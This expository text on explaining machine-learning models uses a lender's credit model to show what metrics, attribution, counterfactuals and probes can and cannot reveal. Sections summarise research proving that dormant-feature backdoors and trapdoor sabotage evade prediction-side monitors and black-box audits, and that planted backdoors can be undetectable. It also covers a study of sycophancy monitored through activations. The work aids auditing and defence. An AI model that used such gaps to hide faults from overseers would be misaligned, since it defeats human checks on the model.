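Here $f$ is the real phenomenon, $h^{*}$ is the model trained to predict it, and $g^{*}$ is the explanation that method $E$ produces from the model. The link $\phi$ is the model's success in tracking the phenomenon. Researchers test reliability by comparing the model's predictions with real outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison examines what causes the outcomes, so good results on both don't show whether the model reaches its predictions in the same way that the world produces the outcomes.

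Their first case is a set of neural networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images from the original sources, but lost about half their performance at new hospitals. Explanations showed that they relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an image. The researchers confirmed this by swapping markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers correlated with the diagnosis because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The explanations were faithful, but people needed to know about radiology and the images' sources to recognise that a patch of lung was a good reason for a diagnosis and a marker was not.

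Performance fell in that case, so a metric could have revealed the problem. Oh and Jin's second case is harder to detect. Suppose a model relies on how patients are positioned for the X-ray, and sick patients are positioned differently from healthy ones in every testable population. Its record will then be identical to that of a model that detects the disease. Researchers could tell the two models apart by testing them on a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. Since such patients never appear in the data, researchers would have to create the case or find a ward that positions everyone alike.

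In the third case, the model is right about every possible input and relies on nothing spurious. Even then, a faithful account of the model might not describe the phenomenon's real structure, because two mechanisms can produce identical behaviour while working differently inside. The model's reliability and the account's faithfulness would be perfect whether or not the account described that structure.

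Oh and Jin accept that building known causes into a model's design can ensure that a faithful explanation reflects them. But the knowledge then comes from whoever chose the design, and the model may still carry out each step differently from the real process. They conclude that explanations of reliable models can suggest hypotheses about the world, provided other evidence supports them, but cannot establish those hypotheses alone.

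The refused applicant can largely ignore this problem because she is asking about the lender's decision, so she needs facts about the model. It matters if she treats the explanation as financial advice. Afroogh and colleagues describe how a default model might use age only to remove age-related effects from other variables, so that age influences its estimates without having any direct relationship with default. Debt could play a similar role. The lender can truthfully tell her that lower debts would have reduced her estimated risk of default to 14 percent, but paying off debts might not make her more likely to repay a new loan. To find out, the lender would have to study borrowers, for instance by helping a random half of them reduce their debts and comparing the two halves' default rates.

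## Proofs about what performance records cannot reveal

The argument that metrics do not explain a refusal still needs a proof that models can rely on different inputs and have the same metrics. Two simple credit models provide one. Both receive an income score and a postcode score, each between 0 and 1. Model A approves anyone whose income score is at least 0.6, and model B approves anyone whose postcode score is at least 0.6. Richer applicants have come from richer postcodes so consistently that everyone on record has the same score on both, so the two models make the same decisions about all of them.

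| Application | Income score | Postcode score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On record | 0.4 | 0.4 | Refuses | Refuses |
| On record | 0.5 | 0.5 | Refuses | Refuses |
| On record | 0.8 | 0.8 | Approves | Approves |
| Not on record | 0.7 | 0.5 | Approves | Refuses |

Because the two models give the same answer on every recorded application, they have the same accuracy, precision and recall. If each model also turns its score into a probability by the same formula, their calibration error and conformal coverage match too. Loan officers receive identical recommendations, so they have no reason to override one model more often than the other. Input drift indices are the same because they don't depend on the model. Latency should also match, since each model makes a single comparison.

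Either model would refuse an applicant who scores 0.5 on both. If she raises her income score to 0.7 and keeps the same address, model A approves her and model B refuses her again. So the correct explanation of what would have changed her result differs between the models, even though their metrics are identical. Someone could identify the lender's model by reading the rule or by submitting one trial application with unequal scores, but not from the dashboard.

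Let $d$ be the income score minus the postcode score, and suppose $d$ is zero for everyone on record. Model A approves when the income score is at least 0.6, and model B approves when the income score minus $d$ is at least 0.6. Only model B relies on $d$, but the two models make the same decisions as long as $d$ is zero, so this difference can't be detected from the records. Here $d$ is a dormant feature, meaning an input that never varies in the checked data.

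### The separation theorem

Shakhovska and colleagues use a dormant feature to prove a result about all performance metrics. They define a prediction-side certificate as anything an analyst can calculate from the joint distribution of a model's inputs $X$, the true outcomes $Y$ and the outputs $f(X)$. This must be the distribution used to check the model before use, which they call the certification distribution $P$. The definition covers all the usual performance metrics and any future ones that use only this distribution.

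Their explanation measure starts from the gradient of the model's score, $\nabla_x s_f(x)$, which gives the rate at which the score changes as each input changes. Averaging the absolute values over a set of reference inputs produces a profile $\varphi_f$, with one number for each input. They then compare this profile with a reference profile $\varphi_0$:

$$F(f)=1-D(\varphi_f,\varphi_0)$$

Here $D$ is the cosine distance, which is 0 when both profiles give the inputs the same relative weight and 1 when they have no inputs in common. The paper calls $F$ explanation fidelity, but $F$ compares a model with a reference model, whereas faithfulness in the usual sense compares an explanation with a model. Still, if someone attaches an accurate explanation of the reference model to a different model, a low $F$ means that the explanation no longer fits.

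The theorem lets the reader choose any fidelity gap $\beta$ between 0 and 1 and any accuracy loss $\gamma$ between 0 and one half. There are then two models $f$ and $f'$, a certification distribution $P$ and a deployment distribution $P'$ such that:

- every prediction-side certificate has the same value for $f$ and $f'$ on $P$
- $F(f)=1$, while $F(f')$ is at most $1-\beta$
- on $P'$, the accuracy of $f'$ is lower than that of $f$ by at least $\gamma$

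The proof constructs such a pair. Suppose the lender's application form has a field $v$, which is 1 if the application came through a broker and 0 otherwise. The lender has never dealt with brokers, so $v$ is 0 throughout its records. Model $f$ gives this field no weight, and $f'$ is a copy of $f$ with a weight $W$ on it:

$$s_{f'}(x)=s_f(x)+W\,v(x)$$

1. For every applicant in $P$, $v$ is 0, so the extra term is 0 and the two scores are equal. The joint distributions of inputs, outcomes and outputs are therefore identical, and any calculation on them gives the same result for both models.
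2. The two profiles differ only in the entry for $v$, which is 0 for $f$ and $|W|$ for $f'$. If the other inputs have weights 3 and 4, the profiles are (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, $|W|$). With $W$ at 12, $F(f')$ is 25/(5 × 13), or about 0.38, and it approaches 0 as $W$ grows. Some value of $W$ therefore produces any gap below 1.
3. The lender starts accepting applications from brokers. If a high score means default and $W$ is large enough, $f'$ predicts default for all of these applicants. Suppose 80 percent of them would repay, and $f$ is right about 90 percent of applicants from either source. Then $f'$ is right about only 20 percent of the brokers' clients. If they make up half of all applicants, its overall accuracy is 55 percent, against 90 percent for $f$.

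Any monitor in this class therefore has a detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate, so it cannot detect $f'$ better than chance. A test that flags the sound model 5 percent of the time also flags the compromised one 5 percent of the time, and a larger sample does not help. The result holds for finite samples as well as whole distributions, once the analyst has fixed the test's own random choices, such as how it splits the data.

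Shakhovska and colleagues checked the construction on a synthetic problem. They trained a logistic model, added an input that was always zero, and gave it a weight of 8 in a copy of the model. Then they activated the input.

| Measure | Original model | Copy with the extra weight |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal coverage | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| Accuracy before the shift | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Calibration error | 0.020 | 0.020 |
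| Explanation fidelity | 1.00 | Below 0.19 |
| Accuracy after the shift | 0.824 | 0.409 |

The two models' predictions were identical before the shift, necessarily so because the models compute the same thing when the extra input is zero. The sizes of the two gaps depend on the weight the researchers chose and the cases in which they activated the input. So the check confirms that the construction works, but unlike the paper's experiments with poisoned and drifting data, it is not evidence about how models behave after ordinary training.

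### Nearly dormant features

Few real inputs are constant, so Shakhovska and colleagues extend the result to features that vary slightly, with a variance of at most $\varepsilon^2$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the prediction-side certificates of the two models converge, but the gap in fidelity remains. In their numerical check, the two models' coverage differed by less than 0.005 for $\varepsilon$ up to 0.1, and the accuracy gap grew roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon$. The fidelity gap stayed near 0.4.

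The income and postcode models behave in a similar way. Suppose income scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each applicant's postcode score is within 0.01 of her income score, with every difference in that range equally likely. The models disagree only when one score reaches 0.6 and the other does not, which happens for about 0.5 percent of applicants, or about 2 in every 400 and 500 in every 100,000. Their accuracy can therefore differ by at most half a percentage point, which is easy to dismiss as noise.

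But the claim that every certificate converges is too strong under the paper's own definition. The joint distribution pairs each applicant's inputs with the model's output, so an analyst can look up the 500 cases. If the lender's model approved someone with an income score of 0.595 and a postcode score of 0.604, the lender is not using model A. If the log contains the scores of a linear model, an ordinary regression can recover $W$ exactly, provided that $v$ varies independently of the other inputs. Shakhovska and colleagues say that the proof uses a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much a result can change when the data change slightly. Such a bound can apply to averages like accuracy, but it does not cover every calculation on a log. Nearly dormant features are therefore mainly a problem for people who look only at summary figures, although the full log is no better than the dashboard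 when a feature is exactly dormant.

A feature can also be rare without being constant. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, analyses models that behave differently on a small share $\varepsilon$ of the cases used for checking. If one application in 1,000 comes through a broker, an analyst needs 1,000 applications on average to find the first, and 2,996 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Srivastava also proves a lower limit on how well anyone can predict the later error rate from $m$ such cases. For at least one of two models, one safe and one unsafe, the average error of the prediction is at least:

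$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

Here $\delta$ is the share of affected cases after deployment, and $L$ is the difference in error rates between affected and ordinary cases. Suppose half of later applications come through brokers, and the unsafe model misjudges 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the others. The limit is about 8 percentage points with 100 earlier cases and about 0.4 points with 3,000. More data can solve this problem, but not the one in the separation theorem, where the feature never varies.

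### Monitoring after the shift

The theorem concerns what people can certify before conditions change. Shakhovska and colleagues state that it does not cover detectors that work on deployment data. This is a large exception for operational monitoring, because monitoring continues as long as the system runs.

In the broker example, a drift alarm on $v$ would go off almost immediately. The reference share of broker applications was zero, so the population stability index becomes infinite as soon as one arrives, unless the analyst has replaced the zero with a small number. But the alarm would go off with either model, so to learn that something is wrong with $f'$, the lender could look at refusal rates by source. A few dozen refusals in a row for brokers' clients would be enough to make someone investigate.

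Accuracy would be much less useful here. Since $f'$ refuses all the brokers' clients, the lender's accuracy on completed loans might look fine indefinitely.

A change in the link between income and postcode can be harder to notice, because the drift index for each score may stay at zero. An index for the difference between the scores would rise, but someone has to think of monitoring it.

Runtime monitoring can therefore reveal some failures that no earlier record could, though only after the new cases start to arrive. A lender can reopen a few dozen applications, but a hospital may not be able to undo its first few dozen treatment decisions.

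### Closed models

Many organisations buy a model from a vendor and can only send it inputs and receive outputs. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that nobody can certify such a model against this kind of failure before deployment "under the theorem's information constraints". They recommend arrangements that give someone structural access, such as auditing the model at the vendor or depositing its weights with a third party.

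This conclusion doesn't follow for a buyer who can choose the inputs. The theorem covers outputs on cases from $P$, where $v$ is always 0. A buyer can take one stored application, change $v$ to 1 and submit both versions. If the vendor returns raw scores, they will differ by $W$ for $f'$ and be identical for $f$, so two queries can distinguish the models without access to their weights. The qualification about information constraints keeps the statement technically correct, but those constraints don't apply to someone who can submit any input.

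Access to the weights is not always enough either. Suppose $f'$ added $Wv^2$ to the score instead of $Wv$. The gradient for $v$ would be $2Wv$, which is zero whenever $v$ is zero. An auditor who computed every gradient, but only on the recorded applications, would find no difference between the models. The definition of $F$ avoids this problem by requiring reference inputs in which every feature varies. To expose a dormant feature with gradients or queries, an auditor has to use inputs beyond the recorded cases.

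Queries also have practical limits. The buyer can test a field only if she thinks of changing it and the vendor's interface accepts it. With 50 yes-or-no fields, she can change each one separately in 50 queries and each pair in another 1,225, but testing every combination would take about a quadrillion queries. A vendor could also answer test queries with a different model from the one it deploys.

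Srivastava proves two results about testers who choose their own queries. In one, the model misbehaves on a randomly scattered share $\varepsilon$ of all possible inputs, so every query has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of exposing the fault, whichever input the tester picks. Such a fault would also be rare in use. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.001, the same $L$ as before and 100 queries, the error in estimating risk that the result guarantees is less than 0.02 percentage points.

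A fault can be common in use and still almost impossible for testers to find only if someone knows a secret. Srivastava constructs such a case from a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a key. Every deployed input activates the fault, yet no efficient tester without the key does noticeably better than guessing. The proof also requires that testers cannot compute the function themselves, since otherwise they could generate inputs that activate the fault. This result limits testing of closed models against deliberate sabotage, but it does not apply to an ordinary form field that a buyer can change.

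Srivastava also calculates how many cases an inspector needs when she can read the model's internal state. With a probe that classifies affected and ordinary inputs correctly 90 percent of the time, she can estimate the error rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, from about 61,700 deployment cases and as many earlier ones. But this inspector receives cases from deployment, which the outside testers do not. If she also knew the outcomes of those cases, she could get the same guarantee by averaging the errors on about 740 of them. Comparing her with the outside testers therefore does not isolate the value of looking inside the model.

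### How common such pairs are

A proof that two such models exist does not establish that a given lender has one. Shakhovska and colleagues call their construction an "existence witness" and say they do not claim that deployed models typically contain a dormant feature. They do give realistic examples of such features, including a trigger that an attacker has planted and a sensor channel that is silent in normal conditions.

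A neural network can also end up with an unwanted weight by accident. If an input is zero in every training case, ordinary training does not adjust the weights attached to it, so they stay at their random starting values unless the procedure shrinks all weights. The model will then respond arbitrarily if that input becomes nonzero.

The best evidence that the problem is common concerns a looser version of it, in which models perform equally well but don't have to produce the identical outputs on every recorded case that the theorem assumes. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes training procedures that can produce many models with equally good performance on held-out data. It gives examples from medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and other fields in which such models behave very differently in deployment.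 People usually choose between models by comparing performance, which can't distinguish these models.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes a way to measure underspecification, which is how much the data leave undecided. The method takes the largest set of models that fit the data about equally well but make different predictions elsewhere, out of all the models a training procedure could consider. The degree of underspecification is that set's share of the total volume of possible models.

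The credit example shows how large such a set can be. Models A and B are the two ends of a family of rules that approve an applicant when $a \times \text{income} + (1-a) \times \text{postcode}$ is at least 0.6, for any $a$ from 0 to 1. These rules all make the same decisions on the records, where income and postcode scores are equal. For the applicant with an income score of 0.7 and a postcode score of 0.5, the weighted score is $0.5+0.2a$, so a rule approves her only if $a$ is at least 0.5. Half of the family would approve her, and the records provide no basis for preferring that half.

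### Limits on explanation methods

Methods that examine a model also have limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some training methods a malicious developer can plant a fault that nobody can feasibly detect, even with the full model and its training data. With ordinary models, a more common problem is that the explanation method does not answer people's question.

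SHAP, a popular method, assigns each input a share of the difference between one output and the average output. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, distinguish two common versions. The observational version estimates the effect of knowing only some of the inputs by averaging over cases that share those input values. The interventional version fills in the missing inputs with values from the whole population, even if this creates combinations that nobody has recorded.

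Only the interventional version of SHAP distinguishes the income model from the postcode model. Suppose scores are spread evenly, so that either model approves 40 percent of applicants, and take an applicant who scores 0.5 on both income and postcode. The observational version assigns −0.2 to income and −0.2 to postcode, whichever model the lender has. The interventional version assigns −0.4 to income and 0 to postcode for model A, and the reverse for model B. Observational SHAP depends only on the joint distribution of the records, so the separation theorem applies to it as it does to accuracy, even though people use it as an explanation.

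The interventional version can fail in other ways. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods that are complete and linear. A complete method gives contributions that add up to the gap between the output and the average. When inputs do not interact, a linear method gives each input the contribution it would have alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's gradients along a path from a baseline case to the actual one.

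Suppose a model estimates an applicant's risk of default from her debt alone. The average estimate is 12 percent, and hers is 22 percent. Because debt is the only input, completeness requires its contribution to be the full difference of 10 percentage points. The contribution is the same whether paying off a little debt would lower her estimate or, because of an odd dip in the model, raise it, so someone who knows only the contribution cannot tell which would happen.

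Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with many inputs, provided the class of models is flexible enough, as neural networks of moderate size are. For any two ways a model might behave near the applicant, there is a model that behaves the first way and another that behaves the second, and both have the same attribution. Suppose an analyst uses a rule to decide from the attribution whether paying off debt would help, and the rule returns yes at least 80 percent of the time for every model where it would. Then there are models where paying off debt would not help and the rule still returns yes at least 80 percent of the time, or arbitrarily close to it, so the analyst could do as well by guessing without the attribution.

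This is a worst-case result, so the researchers also tested ordinary networks on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They trained ten networks for each dataset and asked whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

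The remedy they can guarantee is to run the model many times with different inputs. If the output cannot change too abruptly, enough runs will show whether it depends on a given input. Their example involves ten inputs that might act together, such as the pixels of a watermark. About 20,000 runs give more than a 90 percent chance of detecting a change of over 1 percent in the output when the inputs change by 5 percent. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs, but the test requires no access to the model's weights. The lender's analyst performed the same kind of test by changing the debt figure.

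Günther and colleagues raise a problem for counterfactual explanations too. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the Rademacher complexity of the set of models that could have produced the output. Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of models can fit random noise. A counterfactual explanation fails this test if nothing limits how complicated the model can be. For example, we can know that the lender would have approved the applicant with debts at 36 percent of income without knowing what it would have done at 35 percent.

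They conclude that current explanations of single cases are meaningless unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation also holds for similar cases. That is too strong if an applicant wants to know one fact about her refusal, since she does learn that lower debts would have changed it. The objection is serious if she wants advice, because her age, income and time in the job will also have changed by the time she applies again. The analyst should therefore rerun the application with a range of debt figures and small changes to the other fields. The lender could also use a model whose estimate is guaranteed never to rise when debts fall.

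Retraining causes a further problem when inputs are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In the income and postcode example, a faithful ranking puts income first for model A and postcode first for model B. A stable ranking keeps the same order for equally good models, so it must be wrong about one of them. A tie would avoid the contradiction, but a complete ranking has to put one input ahead of the other.

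The effect can be large even when the two inputs are not perfectly correlated. For models built from boosted decision trees, the paper derives a ratio of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ between the attributions of two inputs with correlation $\rho$, before an empirical correction. At a correlation of 0.9, one input's attribution is about five times the other's.

A lender that retrains its model every month could therefore move from model A to model B without any metric changing. The true reason for a refusal would change from income to postcode. An applicant who had spent the year raising her income on the lender's advice could then be refused again, even though each explanation was faithful to the model in use at the time.

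## How structural explanation methods work

The methods that provide structural evidence about a model fall into five families.

| Family | What the analyst examines | What she wants to learn | Access she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable models | The model's own rule, such as a table of points | How any input leads to an output | The whole model, in a form people can read |
| Feature attribution | Outputs for altered inputs, or gradients | How much each input raised or lowered this output | Queries and reference cases, plus gradients for some methods |
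| Counterfactual explanations | Outputs for altered inputs | What change would have produced a different result | Queries |
| Concept tests and probes | Activations, the numbers a neural network computes between input and output | Whether the network represents an idea that people recognise | Activations and labelled examples |
| Analysis of internal components | Activations and weights, and outputs after changing them | Which parts of the network produce this output | The ability to read and alter the network as it runs |

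### Interpretable models

Suppose the lender replaced its model with a scorecard, which adds and subtracts points for facts about each applicant. Everyone starts with 620 points. The scorecard subtracts 35 for debts above 40 percent of income and 20 for less than three years in the job, and adds 25 for a clean payment record. The cut-off for a loan is 600. The refused applicant has debts at 45 percent of income, a new job and a clean record, so she scores 590. A loan officer can see that she would have got the loan with either lower debts, which would have raised her score to 625, or a longer time in the job, which would have raised it to 610.

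An additive model replaces the points with a curve for each input and adds up the readings:

$$f(x)=a_0+\sum_j a_j(x_j)$$

A small decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, and anyone can follow an applicant's path through it.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) define interpretability as the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. If a model meets this standard, the analyst can find even a dormant feature by reading its structure. For example, if the scorecard deducts 200 points for applications from brokers, the analyst can see the deduction even if no broker has ever submitted an application.

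Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, call such explanations introspective because they come from the process that made the decision. They contrast these with post-hoc rationalisations, which an outside observer could construct from the model's behaviour, and warn that users may be unable to tell which kind they have. They also note that a printout of every weight in a deep network would technically be introspective, but nobody could use it.

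Readability depends on a model's size and its inputs. A tree with six levels of questions can have 64 endpoints. If one line of a scorecard is a rating from a credit bureau's own opaque model, the loan officer can say that the rating lowered the applicant's score by 40 points but not why she got that rating. Additive models also cannot represent interactions between inputs. If debt is dangerous mainly for people with irregular incomes, a single curve for debt has to average over people with regular and irregular incomes.

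### Feature attribution

If the lender keeps its opaque model, the analyst can use an attribution method such as SHAP. The contributions that SHAP assigns are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ inputs and $v(S)$ the model's expected output when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The contribution of input $i$ is

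$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the change in expected output when input $i$ is added to the inputs already known. The fraction weights these changes so that every order of revealing the inputs counts equally. With two inputs there are two orders, so each change has a weight of one half.

As a test, suppose the income and postcode models now return a score instead of a decision. Model A returns the income score and model B returns the postcode score. Each person on record has equal income and postcode scores. Both scores average 0.6, and the applicant has 0.5 on each. Either model therefore gives her 0.5, leaving a difference of −0.1 from the average to divide among the inputs.

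The contributions depend on whether the analyst uses the observational version of SHAP, which relies on the data distribution, or the interventional version.

| Known inputs | From the data, either model | By intervention, model A | By intervention, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Income only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Postcode only | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

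With the data distribution, income's contribution is ½(0.5 − 0.6) + ½(0.5 − 0.5) = −0.05. Postcode's contribution is the same, so each input gets −0.05 whichever model the lender has. With intervention, income's contribution in model A is ½(0.5 − 0.6) + ½(0.5 − 0.6) = −0.1 and postcode's is 0. In model B, income gets 0 and postcode gets −0.1.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a yes-or-no version of this example to argue for intervention. They distinguish an applicant's real characteristics from the values typed into the model. Characteristics such as income and postcode influence each other in complicated ways, but the typed values cause the output directly, and an analyst can change one value without changing the others. The analyst therefore needs no theory of how income and postcode are related in the world.

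The inventors of the SHAP software defined the contributions using the data distribution, found them hard to compute, and approximated them by treating the inputs as independent. Janzing and colleagues point out that this approximation is the interventional version. They wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve the software by making it match its original theory.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that intervention is not always better and that the choice depends on the application. They found that one version worked better for credit risk and the other for biological discovery. A biologist may care less about the model than about which genes carry information on a disease. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) adds that some researchers consider it a merit when an attribution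 credits inputs that have no direct effect. An auditor, for example, might want to know that ethnicity predicts the inputs of a model that never receives it. But the refused applicant is asking about the model that refused her, and the version based on the data distribution gives her a misleading answer.

A method can therefore be labelled "explainable" and still supply only behavioural evidence. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent of each other, which is rare in credit data. A lender buying an explanation tool should find out whether it runs the model on altered applications or only summarises the recorded ones.

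Intervention can also mislead, because it relies on combinations of inputs that do not appear in the data. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured this effect in partial dependence curves, which show a model's average output when an analyst sets one input to a chosen value for everyone. They added up the curves and checked how well the total reproduced the model's output. On artificial data with a correlation of 0.85 between every pair of inputs, the total reproduced about 90 percent of the variation in the output of tree-based models, but only 54 percent for a neural network and 62 percent for a support vector machine. They suspect, but have not tested, that smooth models extrapolate wildly where there are no data and that trees cannot.

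Integrated Gradients uses a straight line from a reference case $x'$ to the applicant's inputs $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For model A, the gradient is 1 for income and 0 for postcode at every point on the line. If the reference is the average applicant, income gets (0.5 − 0.6) × 1 = −0.1. If the reference is an applicant with zeros in every field, which many implementations use, income gets +0.5. Both figures are correct, but the first means her income counted against her and the second means it counted in her favour. A lender that reports either figure without naming the reference therefore tells her very little. The method also needs gradients, so it does not work for decision trees, whose output is flat except where it jumps.

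Inputs that act together cause another difficulty. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in a refusal letter. The procedure ranks factors by a type of Shapley value. In the paper's example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. A late payment raises it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally, giving each of the first two factors 2, so a letter limited to two reasons names the late payment and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would have lowered the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the credit-use figure was a mistake,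 the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Changing one factor at a time can still miss factors that matter. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears to matter.

Attribution methods often disagree because they involve so many choices. Sarpong and Commey report a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ordering of inputs. Sarpong and Commey trace many such disagreements to rarely stated assumptions, such as the reference case and the treatment of missing inputs, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. A checklist would let an auditor see what comparison the lender had made, although it cannot remove the limits that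 Bilodeau and colleagues proved.

### Counterfactual explanations

An analyst can avoid dividing up credit by searching for the smallest change that would have led to approval. With the lender's 15 percent cut-off, the search is

$$x^{*}=\arg\min_{x'}\,d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\le 0.15$$

where $d$ measures the size of the change. She needs only to be able to submit applications to the model, so the method also works for a vendor's closed model.

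Most of the difficulty is in choosing $d$. Suppose the applicant could have got the loan by cutting her debts by eight percentage points or by having two more years in her job. To compare points with years, the analyst might divide each by its standard deviation among applicants, say 10 points and 4 years. The changes then measure 0.8 and 0.5, so the search returns two more years in the job. But the applicant might be able to pay off the debts in six months, while the job change would take two years. A useful search has to account for what people can change, and should return several options.

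For images, the smallest change is often meaningless. Neural networks are prone to adversarial examples, in which an alteration too small for people to see changes the output drastically. If a search returned one of these, it would be a true counterfactual, but a doctor would learn nothing from it about the diagnosis.

Some tools skip the search and show the applicant the most similar person the lender approved. For the income and postcode models, with a cut-off of 0.6, that person would have 0.6 on both scores whichever model the lender used, so the advice would be to raise both. Running the models would show that model A requires only a higher income score and model B only a higher postcode score. The comparison is again behavioural evidence presented as an explanation.

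The answer also applies to only one version of the model. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for explanation software that can reconstruct which model, data and settings produced each explanation. Without this ability, a lender that retrains its model every month could not later check an explanation it gave in March.

### Concept tests and probes

Attribution and counterfactuals work well when each input means something, as debt and income do. A single pixel or word fragment usually doesn't, so researchers look for more meaningful units inside the network.

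Suppose the lender uses a language model to rate the letters that some applicants attach to their forms, and an auditor suspects that it marks people down for mentioning illness. She collects letters that mention illness and letters that don't, runs them through the network, and records the activations $h(x)$ at one layer. Then she trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart:

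$$p(x)=\sigma\bigl(w\cdot h(x)+b\bigr)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability, and the weights $w$ define a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to illness. If the probe works on new letters, that layer contains information about illness.

It does not follow that the network uses this information. The letters may simply contain the word "hospital", which the network passes along with everything else. A concept test goes further by measuring how much the rating would change if the activations moved slightly in the direction $w$:

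$$S(x)=\nabla_h f(h(x))\cdot w$$

If $S$ is negative for most letters, a stronger signal of illness would lower the rating. But the direction's accuracy depends on the auditor's examples. If her letters about illness were also longer than the others, she may have found a direction for length.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) distinguishes three modes of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. The modes were most clearly separated in the activations at layer 18. The researchers read off the network's provisional predictions at each layer, and these stayed almost the same as the baseline through layer 22, then changed rapidly from layer 23. A monitor at layer 18 could therefore have distinguished the modes before they visibly affected the predictions. Later layers might still have been using the information from layer 18, and researchers can find out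 only by removing it.

### Internal components of neural networks

Removing or changing something inside a network and then observing the output is called an activation intervention. *Gotta Catch them all* uses one to measure how much of an effect depends on a small set of directions, 32 in this case:

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{ablation}}-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{full}}-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{random}}}$$

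KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, here how far the network's predictions move. Suppose it is 0.41 after removing the chosen directions, 0.05 after removing the same number of random ones, and 0.50 for the full effect. The necessity is then (0.41 − 0.05)/(0.50 − 0.05), or 0.8. A value of 1 means that the chosen directions carry the whole effect, and 0 means that removing them does no more damage than removing random ones. Subtracting the value for random directions is important because removing almost anything from a network disturbs it a little.

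Instead of removing a component, researchers can also copy its activations from one run into another. To find out where the letter-rating model processes illness, the auditor could take two letters that differ only in a sentence about illness, run the model on both, and copy one component's activations from the first run into the second. If the second letter's rating moves most of the way to the first letter's rating, that component carries the difference. Repeating this for many components can reveal a circuit, a group of connected parts that together perform a task.

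Individual neurons are often poor units for this work because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to find better ones. It is a second, small network that rewrites the activations $h$ as a much longer list $z$ in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs $h$ from the list:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d z+b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the entries:

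$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

A researcher then looks at the inputs that activate each entry and gives it a name, such as "mentions of illness". She can change the entry and see what happens to the output.

Each step can go wrong. The reconstruction is never perfect, and what it omits may have affected the decision. The name is a guess based on examples, so it needs support from an intervention. Removing a component can put the network in a state that never occurs in use, and other components may take over its function, making the removed component look unimportant.

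By 2026 some of this research had become working software. Labarta and colleagues describe SemanticLens, which lets people search the components of models that process images and text, and steer those models by changing activations. They still write that what neurons and other components encode "remains largely opaque". People can examine a chosen concept or behaviour, but nobody can fully explain why a large network produced a particular answer. Vendors of closed models usually give no access to activations, so people who use a model through a vendor's interface cannot apply these methods.

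Organisations can also monitor internal activations continuously, which Shakhovska and colleagues count as structural evidence. That classification is reasonable, but such a monitor would miss the dormant broker field. While that field is zero in every application, it adds nothing to any activation, so the sound model and the faulty copy look the same inside. An alarm about unusual activations also isn't an explanation, because it shows only that the network is in an unfamiliar state.

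### Measuring faithfulness

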